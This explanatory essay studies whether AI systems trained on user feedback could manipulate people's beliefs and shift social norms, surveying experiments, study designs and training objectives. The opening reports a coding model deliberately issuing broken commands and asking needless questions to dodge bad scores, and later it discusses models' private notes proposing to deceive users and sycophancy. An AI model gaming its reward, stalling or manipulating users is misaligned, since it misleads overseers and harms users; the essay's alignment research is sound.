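The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, reports that the model twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It first issued deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded cases with broken commands. Later it put off risky edits by asking needless questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and corrected the reward.

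These two deployed systems show that training on real users' reactions can produce unintended behaviour. In both cases, nobody measured whether users' standards changed or what users expected of one another. No study found so far shows a deployed system changing a community's norm to score better.

### Whether a system could plan it

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting their trained models write private notes before answering. In these notes, the models quite often proposed to manipulate or deceive the user, nearly always for the user's supposed good. But they also seemed to be making excuses for whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the situation. A model's notes may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Selection during training would explain the behaviour as well as planning would.

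A planner would need to know how people respond to it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models predicted how far people's beliefs would shift during potentially manipulative conversations. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, but were systematically wrong about their size. That correlation is enough to choose the better of two arguments more often than not, but it leaves a lot of error in a plan with many steps.

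The shifts can be large. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked to a manipulative agent moved 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, while others who saw its tactics pointed out as they talked moved only 3.3 points. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Influence can therefore outlast a conversation, but these experiments measured personal beliefs. To change a social norm, a planner would also have to change what people expect of one another.

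The optimiser would also have to understand the existing norm. *NormGym* (2026) places an AI agent among scripted characters who follow unwritten rules and penalise anyone who breaks them. Strong models mostly followed the rules once told them, but struggled to infer them from the other characters' behaviour. The rules are fixed, so the test cannot show whether an agent would try to change them.

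### Short horizons, repeated retraining and shared deployment

Developers could reasonably object that the assistant in the rent example optimises over a longer period and influences more people than present assistants do. Most of the conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted one or two exchanges, and training over up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, apparently because the method became unstable. *PB-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to adapt to a user's unstated preferences, limits each conversation to eight rounds. It also keeps the simulated user's preferences fixed, so the model cannot raise its score by changing them. If an assistant learned from one rent conversation at a time, it would not be rewarded for making next year's students easier to please, and one conversation hardly affects the town.

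Repeated retraining and shared deployment weaken this objection. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each new version could learn from people who had been using earlier ones. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that systems should learn a community's norms continually from its members, which is in effect a norm target with no final training round. A habit too weak to matter in one flat could also matter if the same model repeated it in every flat in town, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery episode.

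But retraining does not automatically give a system a long horizon. In the rent example, promoting equal shares earns 0.3 in the first period, while the room-size split would earn 0.7. Developers who retrained on each period's ratings would train the habit away long before the norm changed. Retraining is more likely to build up influence that doesn't lower ratings at the start, such as a phrase that students like slightly better and that also makes equal shares sound slightly more normal. Each version would have a short horizon, but the versions' effects on the norm would add up.

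Choosing between versions can also lengthen the horizon, since it resembles population-based training. Suppose the developers test two versions of the assistant, one of which promotes equal shares. If students in the same town use both, both versions eventually benefit from the changed norm, so the test doesn't favour the version that caused it. Context swapping relies on the same effect. If each version has its own towns, the one that changes the norm keeps the benefit and wins on total score after seven periods, or as early as the fourth if the developers compare only the latest ratings.

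OpenAI responded to the flattery by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage advice that people come to regret. But optimising over a longer period also makes slow influence more worthwhile if people end up content with it.

Cursor is exploring versions of its coding model, Composer, for particular organisations. It measures success partly by how often the model's edits remain in the code. Programmers on a team share conventions about how code should look. A model trained on that team alone could score better by learning those conventions, or by gradually getting the team to adopt its own.

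## How to tell whether a system followed a norm or moved it

A team will keep more of a coding model's edits if the model learns the team's conventions, but also if it changes them. Similarly, a forecast that matches a later survey doesn't show whether the rent assistant followed students' opinion or changed it.

To tell whether an assistant followed a norm or moved it, researchers need to know what students would have accepted if the assistant had told them something else, or nothing. They can't observe that directly, so they need to compare these students with other students or other towns. The order of events doesn't settle the question, because a good forecaster also gives the figure before the survey does. A long run of correct forecasts doesn't settle it either, because different forecasts might also have come true if the assistant had made them.

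### Varying what students hear

Suppose an assistant tells students whose rooms are similar in size that flats like theirs usually split the rent equally. In the assistant's logs, those students will accept equal shares more often than others, but they probably would have done so anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out that such a comparison shows only that different predictions go with different outcomes, because both depend on the same facts about people. They propose assigning predictions at random.

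The simplest version for the rent assistant is to leave the figure out of a random half of conversations and compare what the two groups of students accept a term later. Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding a model's help raises serious ethical concerns in medicine, but a student loses little by not hearing a statistic about rent. A bigger problem is that students who don't get the figure may hear it from a flatmate or another assistant.

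Researchers could instead vary the figure within honest uncertainty. If a survey of 900 students puts acceptance at 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the assistant could say 37 per cent to some students and 43 per cent to others. The drawback is the number of students this takes. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number needed in each group as

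*N* = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares who say yes after each prediction, and 3.84 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level.

| Figures the assistant gives | Rise in acceptance per point on the figure | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.5 points | About 21 |
| 37% and 43% | 0.5 points | About 2,050 |
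| 37% and 43% | 0.14 points, as in the opinion-poll experiment | About 26,000 |

Only the first test takes few resources, and it requires telling students things the researchers know to be false. The formula also underestimates how many students are needed. At these sample sizes, the expected difference barely reaches the cut-off, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many students. Finding no difference between 37 and 43 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has no influence. It also doesn't test a figure of 50 per cent, which might be enough to tip the town.

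### When students learn from one another

Any comparison of students within one town has another flaw when it is used to study a norm. Suppose 20 per cent of students accept equal shares before the assistant publishes anything, and seeing its figure makes a student 10 percentage points more likely to accept them. Each one-point rise in acceptance across the town also makes every student half a point more likely to accept them, whether or not that student saw the figure.

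| Who sees the figure | Acceptance among those who see it | Acceptance among the rest | Acceptance in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20% | 20% |
| A random half | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Everybody | 40% | – | 40% |

An experiment that gives the figure to a random half of the students finds a 10-point difference in acceptance between the two halves, but giving it to everybody raises acceptance by 20 points. The experiment misses half the effect because acceptance also rises in the comparison group. If each point of acceptance in the town added 0.8 points instead of half a point, giving everybody the figure would raise acceptance to 70 per cent, and the experiment would still find a difference of 10 points. If reaching half the students were enough to tip the town, nearly everyone in both groups would end up accepting equal shares, and the experiment might find almost no difference.

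Statisticians call this problem *interference*: what happens to one person affects another person's outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, acknowledge that their own methods assume it away, as does most work in the field. With interference, they write, changing one person's prediction is not equivalent to deploying a new model to everyone:

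E[*Y*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ = *x*, do(*f* = *f*_new)] ≠ E[*Y*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ = *x*, do(*Ŷ*ᵢ = *f*_new(*x*))].

Here *Y*ᵢ is person *i*'s outcome, *X*ᵢ their characteristics, *Ŷ*ᵢ the prediction about them and *f* the model. The "do" means that somebody sets the value on purpose. In the rent example, the left side is 40 per cent and the right side is 30 per cent. Ignoring interference may be reasonable for a loan, but not for a conventional norm.

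### Randomising whole towns

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning whole towns at random, so that students who learn from one another are mostly in the same group. They would then compare the 40 per cent in towns that have the figure with the 20 per cent in towns that don't. The US Department of Education ran a similar trial in 2014 in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and had roughly half the schools adopt a system that predicts who will drop out. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with the system, but the other measured outcomes had not changed (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023). *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) compares adverts on the social network X by randomising postal areas, so as to keep one audience from affecting another.

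The drawback is that each town counts roughly as one observation, however many students live there. Suppose acceptance varies between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten towns with the figure and ten without would let researchers estimate the effect to within about 9 points either way, even if they surveyed every student. That is precise enough to detect an effect of 20 points but not one of 5. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 63 towns in each group. Surveys before the release would reduce the number of towns needed, because researchers could then compare changes in acceptance instead of levels.

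A third set of towns, where only half the students see the figure, would show how much students learn from one another. In the example, acceptance reaches 25 per cent among students in these towns who don't see the figure, compared with 20 per cent in towns where nobody sees it. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, also looked for effects on people outside the treated group. They had bots and apparently human accounts give awards to users of Reddit, a discussion site, and tracked whether any change in the recipients' behaviour spread to other users. The awards did not make recipients more active but did encourage direct communication between users.

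### Releasing the assistant in stages

A company that won't permanently withhold the assistant from any town can release it in stages and use the towns still waiting as the comparison. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many towns this might take. It simulated software teams that adopted AI at different times over a year, except for 30 per cent that never did. Twelve teams were enough to detect the effect on how often they released software. Detecting a change of about 4 percentage points in the share of releases that failed took about 48 teams, and testing whether that change depended on a team's capability took 384. The simulation assumed perfect measurement and known adoption dates, so a study of real towns would probably need more.

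A staged release gives misleading results if the company chooses the order of towns for its own reasons. It might start with towns where students already like equal shares. Opinion there could have been changing faster anyway, as it may have been in the US states that chose to legalise same-sex marriage. Choosing the order at random removes this problem. Students also have friends in other towns, so the waiting towns should be far enough away that the assistant's figure doesn't reach them before their turn.

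The system may also change during the trial. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describes a short-video platform that reminded users to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended, because the recommender had been retrained on data from the campaign. If the rent assistant learned from students in the first towns and used what it learned everywhere, the trial would affect the comparison towns too. The company would have to keep the model fixed until the trial ended.

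### Three questions to ask before and after

None of these designs works if the survey measures the wrong thing. "What is a fair way to split the rent?" invites some students to give their own opinion and others to describe the local custom. A survey should ask separately about:

- a student's own attitude: ought flatmates to split the rent equally?
- empirical expectations: out of 100 flats here, how many split it equally?
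- normative expectations: out of 100 students here, how many think flatmates ought to split it equally?

Researchers would ask all three questions before and after the release, in towns with and without the assistant, and check the answers against what flatmates actually pay. Comparing answers to the third question with answers to the first also shows whether the assistant corrected a mistaken belief about other students or created one. If normative expectations move towards equal shares but students' own attitudes don't, the assistant may have persuaded students that they are in a minority when they are not.

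Many experiments on AI measure only changes in people's own positions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded these positions before and after people read an AI answer, and found that people switched to the AI's opposing side in 21.0 per cent of cases.

Asking students whether the assistant influenced them is not enough. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that participants moved their rankings closer to an AI's, but detected no corresponding change in how they evaluated the AI. Before-and-after surveys can also mislead without comparison towns, because researchers would attribute every other change in that period to the assistant. Researchers should also keep the first survey's results private. In the colour game, a public poll was enough to change the norm in most groups, and publishing the survey might change the town's norm too.

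### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company could move people by changing its algorithm. *Performative power* is

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))],

with the sum taken over every person *u* in a population *U*. Here *z*(*u*) is the person's data as things stand, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the company took action *f*. The formula averages the distance between the two over the population and takes the largest average that any available action could produce.

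In the town where acceptance is 0.2 + 0.5θ, suppose the assistant is publishing its stable forecast of 40 per cent. Publishing 0 instead would lower acceptance from 40 to 20 per cent, and publishing 100 would raise it to 70. If *z* is 1 for students who accept equal shares and 0 for the rest, *P* is 0.3, the larger of the two changes, as long as no students move in the opposite direction to the others. If some did, *P* would be larger, because it measures the share of students who change, not the net change in acceptance.

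Investigators don't have to find the most powerful action, because the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on *P*. Hardt and colleagues took such a bound from earlier research on search adverts, where an advert in the first position got 0.0048 more clicks per appearance than one in the second, an increase of 21 per cent. This step assumes that viewers don't influence one another. If students copy one another, an experiment on individuals understates the assistant's power, so its result is still a valid lower bound, but the experiment could overstate that power if they react against one another.

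Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in everyday use. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. Combining the move with adverts or shopping boxes cut them by 66 per cent. The experiment didn't require control of Google's algorithm, so outsiders could test a rent assistant in the same way, with an extension that varied the figure volunteers saw. However, eighty scattered volunteers could show only how individuals respond, not whether a town's norm would move.

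Performative power measures what the company could do, so a high value also doesn't show that a system has moved anything. To find out what the assistant has already done, researchers would compare acceptance with its actual forecast (40 per cent in this town) to acceptance with no forecast (20 per cent).

### What existing records can show

Sometimes nobody ran an experiment, and researchers have only records of what a system predicted and what happened next. If the prediction follows exactly from a person's characteristics, people with the same characteristics always get the same prediction, so the data cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three conditions under which they can:

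1. *The predictions contain some randomness.* A company might, for example, add random noise to protect privacy. In simulations based on census data, even a little noise was enough.
2. *The model is more complicated than the process it predicts.* Suppose acceptance would otherwise rise in a straight line with the difference in room sizes, while the model's predictions follow a curve. If acceptance then follows a curve too, the bend must have come from the predictions.
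3. *The predictions come in a few distinct categories.* The assistant might say "most students here" when its estimate for a town is above half and "some students here" otherwise. Towns with estimates of 49 and 51 per cent are nearly alike, but their students hear different things.

The second condition requires the effect of the prediction to add to the effects of people's characteristics. The third requires this too, but only for conclusions far from the cut-off. The third looks the most promising for norms. If a whole town hears the same words, comparing towns on either side of the cut-off also captures what students learn from one another.

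The Wisconsin study, a 2025 conference paper, shows how well this works in the field. The state's system gives each pupil a continuous score and sorts pupils into risk categories at fixed cut-offs. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs, using statewide data on more than 200,000 pupils from 2013 to 2021. They estimated that a high-risk label, which is meant to bring extra help, raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. Even with this much data, they couldn't rule out that the label had no effect.

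All three conditions also require a record of what the system predicted and for whom. According to *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), such records are usually unavailable. A company that wants to know later whether its assistant moved a norm has to start saving the assistant's answers now.

### When every town already has the assistant

Once people everywhere use a model, no unexposed town remains for comparison. Even if students in one town avoid the rent assistant, they may still get the same claim from a search engine. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which analysed 2.8 million search results, found that AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search in every category of information. Many people may not look beyond the AI's answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI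 summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one, although the data can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

After that point, researchers can still compare one version of the assistant with another. They could give some towns the figure 37 per cent and others 43, and measure the difference. But they can no longer measure the assistant's total effect unless somebody surveyed the towns before its release and kept some of them without it. The podcast researchers had the same problem, and had to use other words to estimate how people would have spoken without ChatGPT.

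The surveys may become unreliable. If students ask the assistant to help them fill in a questionnaire about rent, the researchers will record its view as the students' opinion, and the forecast will look accurate even if nobody's mind has changed. Interviewing students in person would avoid this. Checking what flatmates pay would help too, as long as AI agents haven't negotiated the split.

Slow influence is the hardest to detect. Suppose the assistant raises acceptance of equal shares by one percentage point a year. If each survey covers 1,000 students, two surveys must differ by more than 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and a change that large takes about five years. By then most of the original students have left, and rents and flats have changed. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts caused by a model from shifts with external causes, but both can produce the same trend.

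*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates them by sorting cases into bands and, for a while, replacing the model's predictions with ones that alternate from band to band. If predictions fulfil themselves, cases should build up in the bands where the replacement prediction matches the outcome being tested. An outside cause, such as a general rise in rents, would be unlikely to follow that pattern. The drawback, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, is that the method deliberately gives some people wrong predictions. The rent assistant could keep its alternating figures within the survey's margin of error, but a slow effect would then take even longer to detect.

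## Which acceptance should count, and what each choice gives up

Suppose researchers establish that the rent assistant changed the norm. It falsely told students that people in the town split the rent equally, and enough students believed it that equal splitting became the custom. The company behind the assistant could still say that nothing has gone wrong, because acceptance makes a practice a norm, students now accept equal shares, and the assistant's answer is now correct.

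### When an answer makes itself true

The company's premise has scholarly support. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) hold that collective attitudes determine whether behaviour is appropriate, so if people stopped treating something as inappropriate, it would no longer be inappropriate. They add that a norm can be arbitrary, meaning that people could have settled on a different one, even if some or all of them would greatly prefer the alternative. So the company may be right about the current norm, but the students may still be worse off under it.

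AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) uses two calculators to illustrate the problem. When someone presses 2 + 3, one calculator computes the sum. The other computes what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. If developers accepted the company's defence, the assistant would be like the second calculator. Every norm it could bring about would count as equally correct, so it might as well bring about the easiest.

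One reply is to judge the acceptance by how it came about. Students accept equal shares because the assistant told them something that was false at the time, whatever happened later. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky approves of changes in values that come from learning a new fact and disapproves of changes that come from a drug. A false figure about rent fails that test. True statements are harder to judge. A commenter objects that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded people using only new facts, and Yudkowsky agrees that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead people to different conclusions. He thinks this matters little when one person argues with another, but a great deal when a superintelligence can search a huge number of possible sequences. An assistant could also move the norm without lying, by telling students only about the flats that split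 equally.

Another reply appeals to what students accepted before. Seven in ten accepted the room-size split, and they never decided to give it up. But if earlier attitudes always settled the question, no norm could legitimately change. Tom McCabe, another commenter, asks whether someone born in 1800 who travelled to the present should refuse to listen to modern arguments against slavery. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a subtler difficulty. Suppose a person approves today of the values they will have next year, and next year they will approve of the values they will have the year after, but today they don't approve of that last set. Ord asks whether two good changes then add up to a bad one. A norm could easily change in this way in a town where most students leave within a few years.

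A third reply uses standards that don't depend on acceptance. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, argues that people's emotional responses can be evidence that an action is right but cannot make it right. Under such standards, a rule that charged foreigners double would be wrong, and so would deceiving students about one another. These standards help little in choosing between equal shares and payment by room size if both are tolerable.

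The reply about how the change came about is the strongest of these for a conventional norm, because it doesn't require the old norm to have been better. It also concedes to the company that a newcomer who asks about the custom next year should be told that students split the rent equally, because they do. The assistant was wrong to bring the custom about, but denying now that it exists would make things worse.

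### Courts, campaigners and pollsters

Many people change norms without anyone calling it a malfunction. In their paper on personhood, Leibo and colleagues cite research on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in the law sometimes came before changes in informal norms. With smoking in public places, informal disapproval brought about most of the change well before comprehensive bans. The experiment with invented support figures showed that pollsters can move opinion too.

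Leibo and colleagues use a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that helps explain why these cases seem different. *Primary rules* govern what people do, while *secondary rules* determine, among other things, how other rules become valid. When a legislature changes a law, it acts under secondary rules that people know about, and its opponents can try to change the law back. A campaigner has no such authority but openly takes a side. Pollsters who publish a figure usually say who they asked and when, and other pollsters can publish different figures.

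The rent assistant claims only to describe the custom, so students have no reason to argue with it as they would with a campaigner. It answers each student in private, and nearly all of them may use it. If its developers train it on a norm target, it also scores higher when students come to accept its proposals. A dishonest pollster working for a political party might have several of these features, so they don't separate AI systems from people in principle. But they suggest that the assistant's influence would be more acceptable if it published what it tells students, competed with other sources, and gained nothing from a change in the norm. Whether it gains from a change depends on how developers define the target.

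### Acceptance on a fixed date

Developers could survey the town before they release the assistant and always score it against that survey. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay calls this the obvious fix, because an AI gains nothing from modifying people if their values are defined by what happened before it started running.

Yudkowsky himself doubts that patches work. He imagines an AI told to "Do what I want". It scores 20 if the programmer weakly wants something and gets 20 units of it, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants something else and gets 30 units of that. If the first thing is hard to obtain, the AI will make the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Capping the score doesn't help, because the AI still benefits from making the programmer want whatever it is most certain of providing. An AI forbidden to change the programmer couldn't talk to the programmer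 at all. A fixed date avoids these failures but has other problems.

Philosophers use a similar method, called *rigidifying*. Suppose "wrong" means "what people would disapprove of". Then if a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torture, torture would be permissible, which seems absurd. To avoid this, a philosopher can define "wrong" by the responses people actually have now, and apply that definition to every other time and possible world.

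Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that the resulting property no longer depends on responses in any interesting sense. He compares it to water. People may pick out water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but they are picking out H₂O, and H₂O would still be water if rivers came to carry something else. Likewise, once someone fixes the responses that define wrongness, those responses only pick out some feature of actions, and whether an action is wrong then depends only on that feature.

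In the rent town, the survey picks out payment by room size, so the assistant's target becomes a rule about square metres. This approach would be reasonable for a norm against torture, because people want that standard to hold even if they later change their minds. It works badly for a conventional norm, which consists of the attitudes people actually have. Koons reports that David Lewis considered the same device for theories of value and thought it hid the original worry without removing it. In the rent town, the worry would be why the students who happened to answer the survey should decide for everyone who comes later.

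The drawback appears when the town's students change their minds on their own. Suppose that for five periods 70 per cent of them accept the room-size split and 30 per cent accept equal shares. Then there is a long public argument in which the assistant plays no part, and for the next five periods 80 per cent accept equal shares and 20 per cent accept the room-size split.

| What the assistant proposes | Total score by the original survey | Total score by what students accept at the time |
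|---|---|---|
| Room size for five periods, then equal shares | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Room size throughout | 7.0 | 4.5 |

If the assistant is scored against the original survey, it loses marks for following the students' current views and does best by proposing a split that four in five students now reject.

The assistant may also have a reason to change students' attitudes back. If the score counts every proposal, students' current attitudes don't affect it. But if it counts only splits that flatmates sign, the assistant needs their consent, and it can gain by persuading them that the old rule was right. A fixed date therefore stops an assistant from gaining by creating new attitudes, but it can sometimes still gain by restoring old ones.

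Repeating the survey every year would keep the target up to date with people's views, but the answers would also reflect whatever influence the assistant had during the year. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked someone into an attitude, asking them again may only produce the same attitude. Yudkowsky proposes fixing a question rather than an answer. He would hold constant, among other things, the ways a person would change in response to good arguments, so someone must decide which arguments are good.

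### Acceptance as it would have been without the assistant

Another possibility is to score the assistant by what students would have accepted if it had never existed. This target still moves when students' views change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In the example above, the assistant gets 7.5 for following that change and 4.5 for keeping to room size. But it can't raise its score by campaigning for equal shares. If acceptance of the room-size split would otherwise have stayed at 70 per cent, promoting equal shares for 20 periods earns 6, while proposing the room-size split earns 14.

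Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method of this kind. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs might be an example. The method uses a diagram whose arrows lead from the system's action, through the things it affects, to the system's score. The system can have an incentive to control the delicate part only if a chain of arrows from the action to the score passes through that part.

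A *path-specific objective* cuts those chains. If *a* is the action, *ā* a harmless default action, *Z* the delicate part and *U* the usual score, the objective is

*U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be under *ā*).

The action has its usual effect on everything except *Z*, which the calculation holds at the value it would have had under the default. For example, the assistant could get credit for a proposal that ends a quarrel between flatmates, but not for making students more willing to accept similar proposals.

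Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An agent that maximises its reward pushes the person in. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

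The method needs far more information than a fixed date does. Developers have to estimate how students' attitudes would have developed under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

- simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, which is the most principled method but needs a good model of the whole town;
- assume a rule for how attitudes develop by themselves;
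- freeze attitudes at their present level, which is reasonable if they are unlikely to change much.

Experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. It would help to observe how acceptance develops in towns without the assistant, which is possible only while such towns exist. Developers must also choose the default, meaning what students would do without this assistant. Students might ask older students or a rival assistant that is wrong in a different way.

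A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as the delicate part. Over 100 runs, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But interests still drifted, as they did even when a program chose articles at random, because the simulated readers always grew to like whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. A norm close to its tipping threshold is not stable, because a small unintended push can change it completely.

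This kind of target can also block a welcome change. Suppose most students privately reject the room-size rule but think that others support it. The assistant publishes an accurate survey, students learn that most of them reject the rule, and the town switches to equal shares. Without the assistant, students would have stayed mistaken about one another's views and kept accepting room-size proposals. If the target is always what students would accept in that imaginary town, the assistant has to keep proposing the room-size rule even though most students in the real town reject it.

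Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the default from the present situation at each decision. Once the town has switched, the assistant starts from the new attitudes. But it does the same after influence that nobody wanted. In the ice cream example, an agent that sometimes acts at random may push the person in by accident, and it then takes the short way. An assistant that accidentally moved the town by one point a year would use each year's result as the new baseline.

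### Short horizons and penalties

Giving an assistant a short horizon is the easiest way to limit its influence because it requires no information about students' attitudes. In the earlier example, promoting equal shares is worthwhile only over more than seven periods, so an assistant that plans six periods ahead will follow the existing norm. It can still adapt when people in the town change their minds on their own. However, it can also persuade students within a single conversation, and it may be less useful to flatmates who want an arrangement that lasts all year. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system plans only one step ahead. Retraining and selection can make a system behave as if its horizon were longer than the one its developers set.

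Penalties act on influence directly. Suppose the assistant's score is the share of students who accept its proposal, minus λ times the difference between current acceptance and what it would have been without the assistant. Moving acceptance of equal shares from 30 to 100 per cent eventually raises the first part of the score from 0.7 to 1.0, but the penalty subtracts 0.7λ. If λ is 0.43 or more, the campaign doesn't raise the total score over any horizon.

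That calculation depends on knowing what students would have accepted otherwise. If developers measure the distance from the original 30 per cent instead, the assistant is penalised for changes it didn't cause. If public argument raises acceptance of equal shares to 80 per cent, the assistant's best score falls to about 0.8 − 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.59. It would score 0.7 if it could talk students out of changing their minds, so the penalty would reward the kind of influence it was meant to prevent.

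Even with the right baseline, a penalty applies equally to true and false statements. The chart in Riyadh brought men's estimates of their neighbours' opinions closer to the truth. A system penalised for every change in normative expectations would have withheld it. Developers could exempt the correction of factual errors, but someone would then have to check the facts, and a system could still choose which errors to correct.

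Farquhar and colleagues distinguish path-specific objectives from penalties for changing attitudes. A path-specific objective gives the assistant no reason to change attitudes in order to raise its score, while a penalty gives it a reason to avoid changing them at all. The penalty protects better against accidental changes, but it also does more to stop the assistant from telling students anything useful.

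### What students would accept on reflection

All of these targets use attitudes as they stand at some date. Developers could instead count only acceptance that would remain after informed reflection. They might tell students how the assistant had influenced them, what other students really think and the drawbacks of each rule, and then ask which split they accept. In principle, this would filter out the effects of deception while still letting good arguments change the norm.

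The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), which would have an AI act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together. Nobody can observe what people would want after such reflection, so developers would have to predict it. The proposal also assumes that reflection would produce a definite answer.

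Koons objects that how people respond under ideal conditions depends on the moral commitments they bring with them. Even with full knowledge and a vivid imagination, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating meat, and someone else might still approve of painless killing for food. Requiring people to start with the correct commitments would be circular, and people with no commitments would respond too crudely to settle much. The order in which people hear the arguments could also matter, and Yudkowsky suggests looking for what the results of all the possible orders have in common.

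In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that ideal discussion would lead everyone to a single ethics. They argue that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think, such as whether a fair division should be equal or depend on need, effort or rank.

A further difficulty is that people may, on reflection, approve of a conventional norm that deception created. Suppose nearly every flat in the town now splits the rent equally, and students then learn that the assistant's original figure was false. Each of them can still reason that everyone else splits equally and expects it, so they had better do the same. They still accept the norm when fully informed, although it would never have arisen without the false figure.

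Developers could instead ask which rule students would choose for the whole town if they could start again. Thinking about this could make the three flatmates less concerned with what each rule costs them, but they might still disagree about whether to split the rent per person or by floor area.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change the people who judge them. The table applies these objectives to the rent town, where an objective must specify whose judgement is used to score each proposal.

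| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Students as they are in each period | Rewards changing their attitudes |
| Final reward | Students as they are at the end | Ignores anything they objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Students as they were at the start | Tends to lock in old attitudes |
| Natural shifts reward | Students as they would have been without the assistant | Rules out improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
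| Constrained real-time reward | Students in each period, but their attitudes must develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Students now, with no thought for later periods | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Students with the attitudes that developers consider correct | Developers must choose those attitudes |
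| ParetoUD | Students with any attitudes they could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even more open to influence than real-time reward. In the rent example, changing the norm takes three periods. Real-time reward includes the low ratings from those periods, so changing the norm scores higher than following it only over more than seven periods. Final reward is based on the attitudes students have afterwards, applied to all three periods, so promoting equal shares scores higher as soon as the norm has changed (3.0, against 2.1 for following the old norm). Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

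*ParetoUD* is their own proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, which means that the system must be at least as good as no system by every set of attitudes a person could come to have. From the policies that pass this test, developers choose one that cannot be improved by one set of attitudes without becoming worse by another. The rent assistant could not propose equal shares to students who might favour dividing rent by room size, or the reverse, because the proposal would be worse than no system by one set of attitudes. It could perhaps still calculate what each student owes under whichever rule the flatmates pick. Influence is allowed when it is good by all the sets of attitudes, as it might be when a tutor makes a pupil care about mathematics.

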